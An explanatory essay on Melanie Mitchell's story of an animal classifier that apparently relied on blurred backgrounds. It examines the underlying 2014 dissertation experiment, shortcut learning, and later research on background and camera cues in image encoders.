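# Melanie Mitchell's story of the animal classifier and the blurry backgrounds

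## What is the story, and what is it meant to show?

Melanie Mitchell tells the story of the animal classifier in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and this one sorted photographs into those that contain an animal and those that don't. It was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from examples instead of hand-written rules. The network seemed to have learned its task, but the student who had trained it then found that it was responding to blurred backgrounds.

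Mitchell is a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. She was teaching at Portland State University when the book came out and is now a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Will Landecker was her doctoral student at Portland State, and he described the experiment in his 2014 dissertation. Mitchell also lists a 2013 paper that she and Landecker wrote with four colleagues on interpreting individual classifications by layered networks, so she was close to the work she describes.

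### The anecdote and its place in the book

The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, an October 2019 review, briefly retells the story. A graduate student trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. He supplied photographs with the right answers, and a procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers so that its outputs matched those answers as often as possible. The network appeared to work, but when he looked more closely, he found that it was classifying pictures with blurry backgrounds as containing animals. The nature photographs in the training set typically showed an animal in focus against a blurred background, and the network had learned that association.

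The pairing of animals with blurry backgrounds comes from the way cameras work. A lens focuses at one distance, and objects nearer or farther away look progressively softer. Long lenses, wide apertures and close subjects reduce the depth of field, which is the range of distances that looks sharp. Wildlife photographers often use long lenses, so the animal is sharp and the trees behind it are blurred. People like this look enough that phones imitate it, and AI Weirdness (2020) describes software that finds the person in the frame and blurs the rest. Someone photographing an empty valley usually wants all of it sharp. The blur therefore depends on where the photographer chose to focus, and a close-up of a flower can have the same soft background as a portrait of a fox.

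In The Christian Science Monitor's version, the network was sorting photographs by blur instead of recognising animals. A weaker version would be that blur was one of several features that made it more likely to answer "animal". Mitchell's moral holds either way, but the network's expected behaviour on new photographs depends on which version is true.

In the book, Mitchell tells the story as part of an argument about how machine learning differs from human learning. SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study guide, places it on page 104, in the sixth chapter, "A Closer Look at Machines that Learn". Mitchell argues that children learn open-ended categories from a few examples and ask questions as they go, while image-recognition networks need enormous labelled collections and a lot of human tuning. She discusses the rare situations that training data miss, a serious problem for self-driving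 cars, and then networks that learn irrelevant correlations, with the blurry backgrounds as an example. She goes on to face-recognition systems with racially skewed errors, the difficulty of finding out why a network gave a particular answer, and images designed to fool networks. The animal story is the harmless case in this series, since a misfiled landscape hurts nobody, but a face-recognition system trained on a skewed collection of faces can hurt people.

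Mitchell's lesson, as quoted by the Monitor's reviewer, is that "the machine learns what it observes in the data", which may not be what a person would observe there. Associations that have nothing to do with the task will serve as well as relevant ones. "Observes" is a figure of speech. Training keeps whatever adjustments reduce the number of wrong answers, and it has no access to people's reasons for labelling a picture as they did. A person looking at a photograph of a fox hardly notices the background, but the training procedure treats both fox and background as pixels that may help to predict the label.

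The reviewer then wrote that computers still have trouble telling whether a photograph includes an animal. The anecdote can't support such a broad claim, since it concerns one network and one collection of photographs. In *New book* (2019), the Santa Fe Institute described the aim of Mitchell's book more modestly, as a caution against trusting automated systems more than they deserve.

### Shortcuts and overfitting

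Researchers now call a rule like "blurred means animal" a shortcut. This use of the word follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, published a year after Mitchell's book. The paper brought together problems that researchers had discussed under several names, including dataset bias and the legend of a network meant to detect tanks.

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting the available examples at random, training it on one part, and then using the other to check whether it also gets unfamiliar examples right. This check is called the held-out test. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same source and share its quirks. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the training examples and the held-out test but fails on data that differ systematically from both. The intended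 rule performs well on all three.

Overfitting is a different failure, which the held-out test is largely meant to catch. An overfitted classifier has learned details peculiar to its training examples, so its accuracy drops on held-out examples from the same collection. A classifier that relies on a shortcut shows no such drop, because the pattern it uses appears throughout the collection.

To demonstrate the idea, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned where the objects were and not what they looked like. At least three rules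 would have fitted the original pictures (the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on similar pictures could not have shown which one the network had learned. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the image, could not have used the position shortcut. The shortcuts a network learns therefore depend on its design as well as its training data.

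Suppose, as an invented example, that a collection has 100 photographs with an animal, 80 of which have blurred backgrounds, and 100 without an animal, 20 of which have blurred backgrounds. The rule "blurred means animal" classifies 80 photographs in each group correctly, so its accuracy is 80% even though it doesn't detect animals. It would also score 80% on a held-out test with the same proportions. In general, if the two classes are the same size, and a share *p* of the animal photographs and a share *q* of the others have blurred backgrounds, the rule's accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2. If blur is equally common in both classes, *p* equals *q* and the accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

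The table compares this rule with three others, also invented, on the assumption that sharpening or blurring the backgrounds does not make the animals harder to recognise.

| Rule | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | Photographs with blur equally common in both classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorise the training photographs and guess on any others | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Blurred means animal | 80% | 80% | 50% |
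| Recognise the animal, with one error in five | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Use blur on a random half of the photographs and recognise the animal on the rest | 80% | 80% | 65% |

The memorising rule is a pure case of overfitting, and the held-out test reveals it. The other three rules get identical scores on that test and differ only in the last column. The size of the drop in that column matters, because a fall to 65% would suggest that a classifier relies only partly on blur, which is the weaker version of Mitchell's story.

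Geirhos and colleagues doubt that collecting more photographs would solve the problem, because a larger collection from the same kind of source usually has the same biases. Most new pictures by wildlife photographers would also have blurry backgrounds. Their examples include networks that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach, and a network that might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass has some connection to cows, but the blur in Mitchell's story comes only from the camera, so it is an odder cue and probably easier for a person to overlook.

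The network didn't make a mistake by the standard that training applied. Geirhos and colleagues point out, in their example of the stars and moons, that a network can't infer from the training data which of several successful rules its designers had in mind. People bring that knowledge to the task from outside, and unless they put it into the data, the design or the tests, nothing in the process will favour the rule they wanted.

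### What Mitchell has said since

Mitchell still makes this argument, although AI systems have changed a great deal. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, lists shortcuts among the reasons why scores on standard tests can overstate a model's abilities, and cites Geirhos and colleagues for the idea. She wants AI researchers to adopt a kind of control experiment from psychology, which removes the suspected cue and leaves the rest of the task intact. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran such experiments on Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or he could not see the questioner's face, because he was reading people's expressions.

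Mitchell gave a recent example in a 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, though she hedged a little about the details. An AI system was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When someone asked it the questions without the diagrams, it could still answer them correctly, apparently because their wording was associated with the correct answers.

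In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review's summer 2026 issue, Mitchell gives a medical example. A neural network classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but it was more likely to answer "malignant" if the image contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in images of malignant lesions but not benign ones. As with the animal photographs, a habit of the people taking the pictures left a visual clue that predicted the label. In this case, they presumably measured the lesions that looked worrying. Mitchell describes being right for the wrong reasons as a long-standing problem in judging what AI systems can do.

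Mitchell's group has tried to measure how often it happens in language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, used 480 puzzles. In each, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The team asked three models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for the finished grid and for the rule in words, and then judged by hand whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers had intended.

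With the grids supplied as text, o3 matched or slightly beat human accuracy. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or fitted the examples for an unintended reason. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. One puzzle called for removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and delete the first two. The colour numbers were an arbitrary code, just as the blur was an accident of photography. The rule fitted every example Gemini had seen but produced the wrong grid on the new one.

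The human percentage is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind roughly 19% of the correct human answers. If none of those rules had been the intended ones, the human figure would come close to o3's, though that seems unlikely. A model's stated rule also might not be what produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid agreed with the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined, which is decent but indirect evidence that it was. They did not test the newer models that have since replaced the ones in the study. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, accuracy understated what it had worked out. It stated an intended rule for 40% of them but produced a correct grid for only 29%.

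Mitchell accepts that such models are useful. When Quanta Magazine asked her about AI reasoning for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), she began with "It works. It improves things". She gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which seems to succeed even though it relies on statistical associations nobody can spell out. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a separate set of critical results, from Apple, as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models, and said it was more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. Mitchell differs with him on that last point. She said "You want the right answer for the right reason", because that allows people to trust a system, including in fields where they cannot quickly check its answers.

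## What did Landecker's experiment do and find?

The animal experiment takes up about four pages of Landecker's dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision* (2014). Much of the dissertation is about explaining why a classifier gave a particular answer, and the animal photographs were the last of several tests of a method he had invented for this. He suspected that networks sometimes got high scores on standard image collections by using what researchers now call shortcuts. For example, his introduction describes a collection where all the faces are indoors and all the other pictures are outdoors, so a classifier could pick out the face pictures by detecting indoor scenes.

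### The network

Landecker used HMAX, a layered model of vision inspired by the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. Its layers alternate between two operations. One looks for specific patterns, and the other takes the maximum of several neighbouring results, so that small changes in an object's position matter less. Landecker's fellow student Mick Thomure wrote the code, and Landecker ran the experiments. The network processed a photograph as follows:

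1. The program converted the photograph to a grey-scale image of 256 by 256 pixels and enhanced the local contrast.
2. Edge filters, each 11 pixels square, measured how closely each part of the image resembled an edge. They covered eight orientations, four scales and two arrangements of light and dark, which produced 64 maps of edges.
3. The next layer kept only the largest response in each small neighbourhood and combined the two light-and-dark arrangements, leaving 32 coarser maps.
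4. The network compared each region of these maps with a stock of stored patches, which were pieces of the same kind of map cut from training images. A perfect match gave a value of 1, and poorer matches gave smaller values.
5. For each stored patch, the network kept only the best match anywhere in the image, at any scale. This reduced the photograph to a list of numbers, one per patch.
6. A linear support vector machine turned the list into an answer.

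After step 5, the network has a list of how good the best match for each patch was, but no record of where that match was, whether on an animal or on the trees behind it. The design also doesn't mark which patches came from animals. If a patch cut from a background helps to separate the two classes, the final step can use it as readily as a patch cut from a face.

A linear support vector machine multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the products. In the animal task, a positive total would mean "animal" and a negative one "no animal". A total far from zero counts as a confident answer. The weights are set by training. If each photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per patch, the weights define a flat boundary through that space. When several boundaries would separate the two classes, training finds the one farthest from the nearest training examples, which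 tends to work better on new examples.

Landecker's network differed from the deep networks that people train today, in which training adjusts the numbers in all or most of the layers to reduce errors. Its edge filters were fixed, and the program copied its patches from training images. The program set only the weights in the last step by finding a rule that fitted the labels. Deep networks were already setting accuracy records when Landecker finished, and he suggested applying his method to them as future work.

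### Tracing an answer back to the pixels

The last step is easy to explain, because each number adds a definite amount to the total. Landecker calls this amount its contribution. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013), a conference paper on the same method, gives the example of a classifier with two inputs, both with a weight of 2. If the inputs are 3 and −1, the total is 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 4. The contributions are 6 and −2, so the answer is positive because of the first input, despite the second.

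A common alternative was the gradient, which measures how fast the total changes when an input changes slightly. Here the gradient is 2 for both inputs, and it stays 2 for both if the inputs are swapped to −1 and 3, although the positive answer now comes from the second input. The gradient therefore doesn't show how much each input added in a particular case, which is what Landecker wanted to know.

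In HMAX, these contributions belong to the stored patches, which mean little to a person looking at a photograph. Contribution propagation carries them back through the layers to the pixels. Each unit of the network that computes a number is a node, and its parents are the nodes in the next layer that use its output. The rule is that a node's contribution is the sum, over its parents, of its share in each parent times that parent's contribution:

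C(*u*) = Σ s(*u*, *v*) × C(*v*)

Here *u* is the node, *v* runs over its parents, and s(*u*, *v*) is the share of *v*'s value that *u* accounts for. Suppose a node accounts for half of a parent with a contribution of 4 and all of a parent with a contribution of −1. The node's contribution is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The program repeats this calculation for every node, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. It then colours the photograph to show which pixels counted towards each answer.

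The shares depend on what the parent node computes. If it takes a maximum, the largest input gets the whole share. If several inputs tie, they split it equally.

At a pattern-matching node, an input gets a larger share the closer it is to the corresponding value in the stored pattern. The share is proportional to exp(−α*d*²), where *d* is the difference between the two values and the constant α sets how strict the matching is. The program divides each of these quantities by their sum so that the shares add up to 1. Landecker used α = 5 for the stored patches. With that setting, if a node had two inputs, one matching exactly and the other off by 0.5, their shares would be about 78% and 22%.

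The real shares were much more even. Each stored patch had 392 inputs (7 by 7 positions in eight orientations), and the network scaled both the inputs and the patch so that the squares of each added up to 1. This makes the individual differences so small that, by this formula, no input can get more than about 3% above an equal share. The method could therefore show which region of a photograph had matched a patch, but it could show little about which details in the region made it a good match.

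Because the shares in each parent add up to 1, the contributions in every layer add up to the classifier's total. Landecker also proved that the method gives the right explanation for networks in which every node computes a linear function (a weighted sum). The pattern-matching nodes in HMAX aren't linear, and he acknowledged that the proof didn't cover his formula for them. He had to test that formula on examples where he already knew the right explanation.

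### Shapes, chairs and dalmatians

In the first test of HMAX, the network learned to tell an L shape from an upside-down L. Landecker gave it 10 training images of each, with the shape in a random position, tilted by up to 5 degrees, on a noisy background. The network had only two stored patches, one around the corner of each shape. He then tested it on images with nine different shapes in a grid, including both kinds of L.

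The totals were close to zero, as they should be when an image contains both classes. The contribution maps, which used a different colour for each answer, were red around the L and blue around the upside-down L, and showed no contribution from the other shapes. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because two patches on a plain, noisy background gave the network far fewer ways to reach an answer than real photographs would.

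Landecker next used photographs of chairs and dalmatians from Caltech101, a standard collection for testing object recognition. He trained the network on 30 images of each, with 1,000 stored patches, and tested it on another 30 of each. Over ten random splits of the images, it averaged 94% accuracy.

Many of the maps looked sensible, with the evidence for "dalmatian" on the dog and the evidence for "chair" on the chair. But some correct answers seemed to come mainly from the background. This was not very surprising in one photograph of a dalmatian, where the background looked rather like the dog's coat. In a photograph of a chair, Landecker couldn't tell why the background had counted as evidence. He looked through the maps and judged that 5 of the 60 test images, or about 8%, were of this kind. He had no formal measure, so another person might have counted differently.

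He also edited a picture to contain both a dalmatian and a chair. The network classified the picture as "dalmatian", and the map showed some evidence for a chair on the right of the picture but stronger evidence for a dalmatian on the dog. So the network responded to the objects in at least some cases. Landecker thought the odd cases could be due to deficiencies in the network or to accidental patterns in the photographs.

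### The animal photographs

For the last experiment, Landecker used AnimalDB, a set of 1,200 photographs, half of them containing an animal. Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007) had used it in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* to compare a larger version of HMAX with people. They showed each photograph to 24 volunteers for 20 milliseconds, followed by a short blank and then a patch of visual noise to interrupt further processing. The volunteers were right about 80% of the time and the model 82%, and both tended to make mistakes on the same photographs.

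AnimalDB's 600 animal photographs came from the Corel library, a commercial collection of stock photographs that researchers on animal detection often used. The other 600 photographs, half of them natural scenes and half artificial ones such as streets and houses, came from a separate database that included an estimate of each scene's average distance from the camera.

Serre and colleagues knew that simple visual cues could spoil the comparison, and chose the scenes without animals to prevent this. They sorted the animal photographs into four groups, from close-ups of heads to small, distant animals, and looked for scenes at roughly matching distances. Close-ups of heads were paired with scenes less than a metre away on average, and the most distant animals with scenes more than 100 metres away. But their description of the selection doesn't mention focus. Matching the distance would not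 have controlled for it, because two photographs taken at the same distance can have very different depths of field.

Landecker's network classified about 78% of the test photographs correctly. He compares this with 80% for Serre and colleagues' model, although their published paper gives 80% as the figure for people. Either way, his smaller network was nearly as accurate as the original.

The dissertation shows contribution maps for four photographs that the network correctly classified as containing an animal. The main evidence for "animal" was on the animal in two of them and on the background in the other two. Landecker also shows maps for three photographs that the network got wrong. Unlike with the chairs and dalmatians, he doesn't estimate how many of the correct answers came mainly from the background.

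After the maps had drawn attention to the backgrounds, Landecker inspected the photographs by eye and noticed that "many animal images have blurry backgrounds", while those without animals tended to be sharp throughout. Mitchell's story is based on this observation. Landecker did not go on to test whether the blur had caused the classifications.

Landecker wrote that the difference in focus was understandable because professional photographers had taken all the pictures. That would explain the blur behind the animals, but not why the other half of the collection lacked it. The separate sources seem a better explanation, since pictures from a database of scenes have no particular subject to isolate.

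Three years earlier, He, Yang and Tsien (2011), in *A Hierarchical Probabilistic Model for Rapid Object Categorization in Natural Scenes*, had found stronger evidence that backgrounds mattered. They ran Serre and colleagues' model on the 300 AnimalDB photographs in the medium-distance group, where the animal appears within a wider scene. The model still tended to classify these scenes as "animal" when they replaced the animals with random noise. When they pasted animals into the scenes that had none, it tended to classify them as "no animal".

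Landecker and his colleagues had changed the animals and left the surroundings alone, so this is fairly direct evidence that the model relied on the surroundings, at least when the animal filled little of the picture. They attributed this to differences between the two sets of scenes. Half of the scenes without animals were artificial, and even the natural ones looked unlike the settings of the animal photographs. They didn't single out blur, which could have been one of several differences the model used.

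### The claim about the visual cortex

Landecker thought the result mattered mainly for neuroscience. Serre and colleagues had argued that a model like HMAX could explain the first moments of human vision, before signals have time to travel back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. The model's human-like accuracy on AnimalDB was an important part of their case. If much of that accuracy came from accidental features of the backgrounds, the similarity between the model's scores and people's is weaker evidence that it works like a brain.

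Landecker wrote, fairly cautiously, that the claim could still be true, but that his version of HMAX did not appear to use the same logic as mammals. The first part seems right, especially since Serre and colleagues also relied on comparisons with recordings from neurons. The second part is less certain, because he didn't test any people or animals. The volunteers in the 2007 study had seen the same photographs, and with only 20 milliseconds to look, they might have used the backgrounds too.

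Another comparison does point to a difference between HMAX and people. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, HMAX was clearly better at classifying scenes than objects, but the human participants were not.

### How the record differs from the story

The version of Mitchell's story in The Christian Science Monitor is broadly faithful to the dissertation but simplifies the result. In the story, the network classifies photographs by blur, whereas Landecker reported that some correct answers came mainly from the background and others from the animal, and noticed the blur separately. His account of the results doesn't describe the network classifying a blurry photograph without an animal as one with an animal, which would have been the most natural example of the behaviour in the story.

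The model in Landecker's experiment also had fixed edge filters, learned from at most 1,200 photographs, and got more than one in five wrong. A reader of the story today would probably imagine a modern deep network, trained on a huge collection and almost always right. Landecker used a published test set whose makers had tried to remove easy cues, which arguably makes the story more interesting.

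The experiment is not in the 2013 conference paper, which Mitchell co-wrote, although Landecker notes in the dissertation that much of the research in its HMAX section had appeared in that paper. In the paper, Landecker and colleagues report only the L shapes and the chairs and dalmatians. They do not mention AnimalDB or blurry backgrounds, and the dalmatians were the only animals the network had to recognise.

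## How good is the evidence that blur was the cue, and do current models use such cues?

The story combines three claims: background pixels drove some of the network's answers, blurred backgrounds were more common in the photographs with animals, and the network used the blur. The last claim is the one people remember, but it has the least evidence.

### What the dissertation supports

Landecker's contribution maps are decent evidence that background pixels mattered. His proofs don't cover HMAX's pattern-matching nodes, so the evidence that the maps are reliable for this network comes mostly from his tests with simple shapes. The maps are also coarse, because with the settings he used, each stored patch covers a square about 43 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide photograph. A patch centred just outside an animal could include part of its outline, and the method would still spread the credit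 over the nearby background. This can't explain evidence far from the animal, though. The model that He and colleagues tested also tended to classify images as "animal" after they replaced the animals with noise, so the claim that the background mattered seems fairly secure for this family of models.

Landecker judged the difference in blur by looking through the photographs. He reported no measurement of sharpness and no count of the blurred backgrounds in each class. A count would have shown how accurate a classifier could be using blur alone. For example, if 60% of the animal photographs and 10% of the others had blurred backgrounds, the rule "blurred means animal" would be right 75% of the time, close to the network's 78%. If the figures were 30% and 10%, the rule would be right only 60% of the time, which would mean the network had learned a good deal besides blur.

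Landecker inferred from these two observations that the network used blur, but he did not test the inference. He wrote only that the backgrounds appeared to contain "spurious statistics" that gave away the answer.

The network could also have used background cues other than blur. For example, some of the scenes without animals showed streets and houses, so straight edges might have counted as evidence against an animal. Blur is also hard to separate from plainness in this network, because its patches record patterns of edges, and a clear sky has few edges even in perfect focus.

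### A test that would decide

An experimenter could test whether blur was the cue by changing the focus of the background, leaving the animal untouched, and measuring the change in accuracy. The experimenter would train the network on the original photographs, as Landecker did, and edit only the test photographs. In animal photographs with sharp backgrounds, the experimenter would blur everything outside the animal's outline. In photographs without animals, the experimenter could blur everything except an animal-sized region in the middle.

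Sharpening a blurred background is harder, because software can only estimate the missing detail. It would be safer to photograph the same animal twice from the same place, once with a wide aperture and once with a narrow one. This would probably require an animal that stays still between shots, or a stuffed one.

If the network relies on blur, blurring the backgrounds should make it label more photographs "animal" in both classes. Its accuracy would then rise on photographs with animals and fall on those without. These changes could cancel out in the overall accuracy, so the experimenter should report each class separately. If accuracy changed little in either class, the story would probably be wrong.

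Editing might also leave a visible seam around the animal, which could act as a new cue. To check for this, the experimenter could cut out each animal and paste it back without changing the focus. Any change in the classifier's answers would then come from the seam.

This experiment should be quite easy today. The original download page for AnimalDB has disappeared, but the data-hosting company Hugging Face has a copy of all 1,200 photographs, listed as *SerreOlivaPoggio PNAS07*. If 600 are kept for testing, an accuracy of 78% would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a change of five points or more should be detectable. Justus-Liebig-Universität Giessen's *All Natural Image Database* offers another 355 animal photographs. For 294 of them, it includes masks that mark every pixel as background, animal or the animal's head.

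### Blur in the Corel library

Vision researchers in Germany had noticed the blur several years before Landecker. In *Classification of natural scenes using global image statistics* (2005), Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner tried to detect animals in 11,000 photographs without looking for animal shapes. Their program measured how much detail each photograph contained at different spatial frequencies. Fine textures and crisp edges produce high frequencies, and broad areas of light and dark produce low ones. Blurring an image mostly removes the high frequencies.

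The program used six frequency bands and eight orientations, and ignored where in the photograph the detail was. It classified 70% of the photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 67% with only the high frequencies and 50%, no better than guessing, with only the low ones. It also reached 67% with only two measurements, of the finest horizontal and vertical detail.

A later conference abstract, *How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, gave a likely reason. Drewes, Huebner and colleagues added the location of the detail to their measurements, which raised the accuracy to 78%. They also found that the animal photographs in the Corel library consistently had a shallow depth of field, with the centre sharp and the upper parts of the image out of focus. The abstract appeared in a journal supplement as *How natural are natural images?* (2008), six years before Landecker's dissertation. Since AnimalDB's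 animal photographs came from Corel, this finding is good independent support for what Landecker saw in the animal half of the collection.

The team then compared Corel with a new set of photographs from Tübingen:

| | Corel | Tübingen | Drop, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 78% | 73% | 5 |
| People | 89% | 81% | 8 |
| "Artifact-independent" classifier | 74% | 62% | 12 |

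Drewes and colleagues concluded that the artifact greatly affected the algorithm while "barely affecting human performance". But in their own figures, people lost eight points and the main classifier lost only five. People may have done worse because the Tübingen photographs were harder, but that could also explain some of the classifiers' losses.

The last row is also puzzling. The classifier that didn't depend on the artifact had the largest drop when the artifact was gone, though one would expect it to have the smallest. The abstract doesn't explain how the team made it independent of the artifact. None of these drops can be taken as a measure of how much the blur helped.

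The location of the useful detail is more convincing. In the Corel photographs, this detail was mainly in the upper half, with little in the centre, whereas in the Tübingen photographs it was mainly in the centre and along the lower border. A classifier that relies on detail above the sharp centre of a Corel photograph is presumably using the background.

Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013), in *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, likewise described Corel's animals as sharp against mostly blurry backgrounds, and its other photographs as sharp throughout. They compared the average amount of detail in photographs with and without animals, using 600 photographs from Corel and 600 from the Giessen database. The averages differed by 33% of a standard deviation in Corel and by less than 12% in the Giessen database, where both kinds of picture were cropped from the same scenes.

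A difference of 33% of a standard deviation is fairly small. If the measurements in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, a classifier using one such measurement would be right only about 57% of the time. A modest overall difference in sharpness would not explain the accuracy of Landecker's network, though the network could have combined many weak cues or responded to where the blur was.

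### Why a correlation is not enough

Research on human vision shows how easy it is to mistake a correlated cue for one that people use. Some researchers suggested that people detect animals at a glance by using the overall balance of high and low frequencies, which differs between photographs with and without animals.

Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Classification of Natural Scenes*, tested this with 400 photographs that were either very easy or very hard for their frequency-based program to classify. People were faster and more accurate on the easy ones, as they should be if they used the same cue. The researchers then equalised the frequencies across the photographs, which reduced the program's accuracy to chance. People did only slightly worse and still found the same photographs easier, so something else must have made those photographs easy.

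Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010), in *Animal detection in natural scenes*, reached the same conclusion with further experiments. People's performance was essentially independent of the frequency cue, even though the cue correlated with how easily they detected the animals. The researchers attributed this correlation to the photographers, who had already separated the animals from the backgrounds. This changed the frequencies and may also have made the animals easier to see, so the correlation could arise without people using the frequencies.

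The same thing could have happened in Landecker's network. Higher accuracy on animals with blurred backgrounds would not have shown that blur was the cue, because those animals might also have been larger, closer to the centre or easier to tell apart from their surroundings. He could have separated these explanations by changing the blur in the photographs, but not by sorting the existing ones by blur.

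The network could still have used blur despite the result for people, since the frequency-based program depended entirely on a cue that people barely used. But the result does mean that an obvious difference between two sets of photographs, together with good accuracy, isn't enough to identify the cue. I think blur is a plausible partial explanation of how Landecker's network classified the photographs.

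### Backgrounds and camera cues in current models

Researchers now have better ways to test for such cues. Many tests involve CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP and similar models are visual encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use.

One popular test uses CounterAnimal, a collection of photos from the wildlife app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal, each photographed in both common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models do noticeably worse on the photos with uncommon surroundings, which suggests that they rely partly on the background.

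The background may explain less of this gap than it seems to. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used software to find the animal in each photograph, then replaced everything else with grey and enlarged the animal. For one CLIP model, the gap between common and uncommon surroundings fell from 15.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Over half of the gap remained, so the photographs in uncommon surroundings were probably harder for other reasons too. Some of the 6.5-point reduction may also have come from enlarging the animals rather than removing the background.

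The team also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that can be directed to focus on part of an image. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence about backgrounds because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole image.

Removing the background helped much more on Waterbirds, a collection that deliberately shows both land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it classified worst. This accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% for the larger of two CLIP models and from 72.9% to 92.5% for the smaller one. The models could evidently recognise most of the birds once the background was removed. These are best-case figures, because the method used the correct label to help choose which part of the image to keep.

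CounterAnimal's weakness is that it compares different photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a stricter design that puts objects from each of 33 classes in front of every background in the set, so the background can't predict the class.

None of these tests isolates focus. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, which examined what information about the camera 47 encoders retain. They collected photographs with recorded camera settings and covered 95% of each image, starting from the centre, so that the subject would reveal little about them. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the settings from each encoder's output.

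The predictions were well above chance for the settings tested, including aperture and focal length, which both affect depth of field. Predictions of the camera's manufacturer were more than 20% accurate with every CLIP-type encoder and more than 30% accurate with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

Such information might not affect an encoder's performance on useful tasks, so the team also tested image search. They took 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same object or scene, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. Every encoder did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, in some cases dropping from nearly perfect to below 85%. The type of camera therefore affected which pictures the encoders treated as similar.

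Ramos and colleagues also changed the sharpness of photographs directly, though across the whole image, not just the background. They classified each test photograph by finding the most similar training photographs. When they arranged the training photographs for each test so that the wrong classes had the same sharpening as the test photograph and the right class did not, some encoders became clearly less accurate. JPEG compression had an even larger effect. When they instead mixed the amounts of sharpening at random, which is more realistic, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform processing.

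The encoders' sensitivity varied a lot, with CLIP-type models the most sensitive and models trained on images without labels or captions the least. Ramos and colleagues suspected that the latter were less sensitive because they train on heavily altered copies of each image. When they trained a CLIP-type model with random colour changes and blurring, it retained much less information about sharpening and compression, though the reduction for camera settings was smaller and less consistent. Random blurring makes sense as a remedy because it makes sharpness a less reliable clue during training. The newest encoders in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

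Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a simple program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each photograph with pictures of good products. They found signs that it relied partly on irrelevant fine detail (high frequencies) in the background. When they switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smoothed away some of this detail, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved. This resembles the test missing for Landecker's network, because the researchers changed a suspected cue and measured how much worse the program performed.

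Kauffmann and colleagues found more familiar shortcuts in larger models. CLIP relied partly on a logo that appeared in pictures of garbage trucks. Its accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture. Two other encoders used the people in photographs of fish as a cue. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other. All three models still classified most pictures correctly, so they were using more than the shortcuts.

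Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also take shortcuts by relying on the wording of a question. *Chimera* (2025) tested 15 such models without the image to see whether they still beat the expected baseline. The effect of this shortcut was about 15% in open-source models, but larger models tended to depend on it less.

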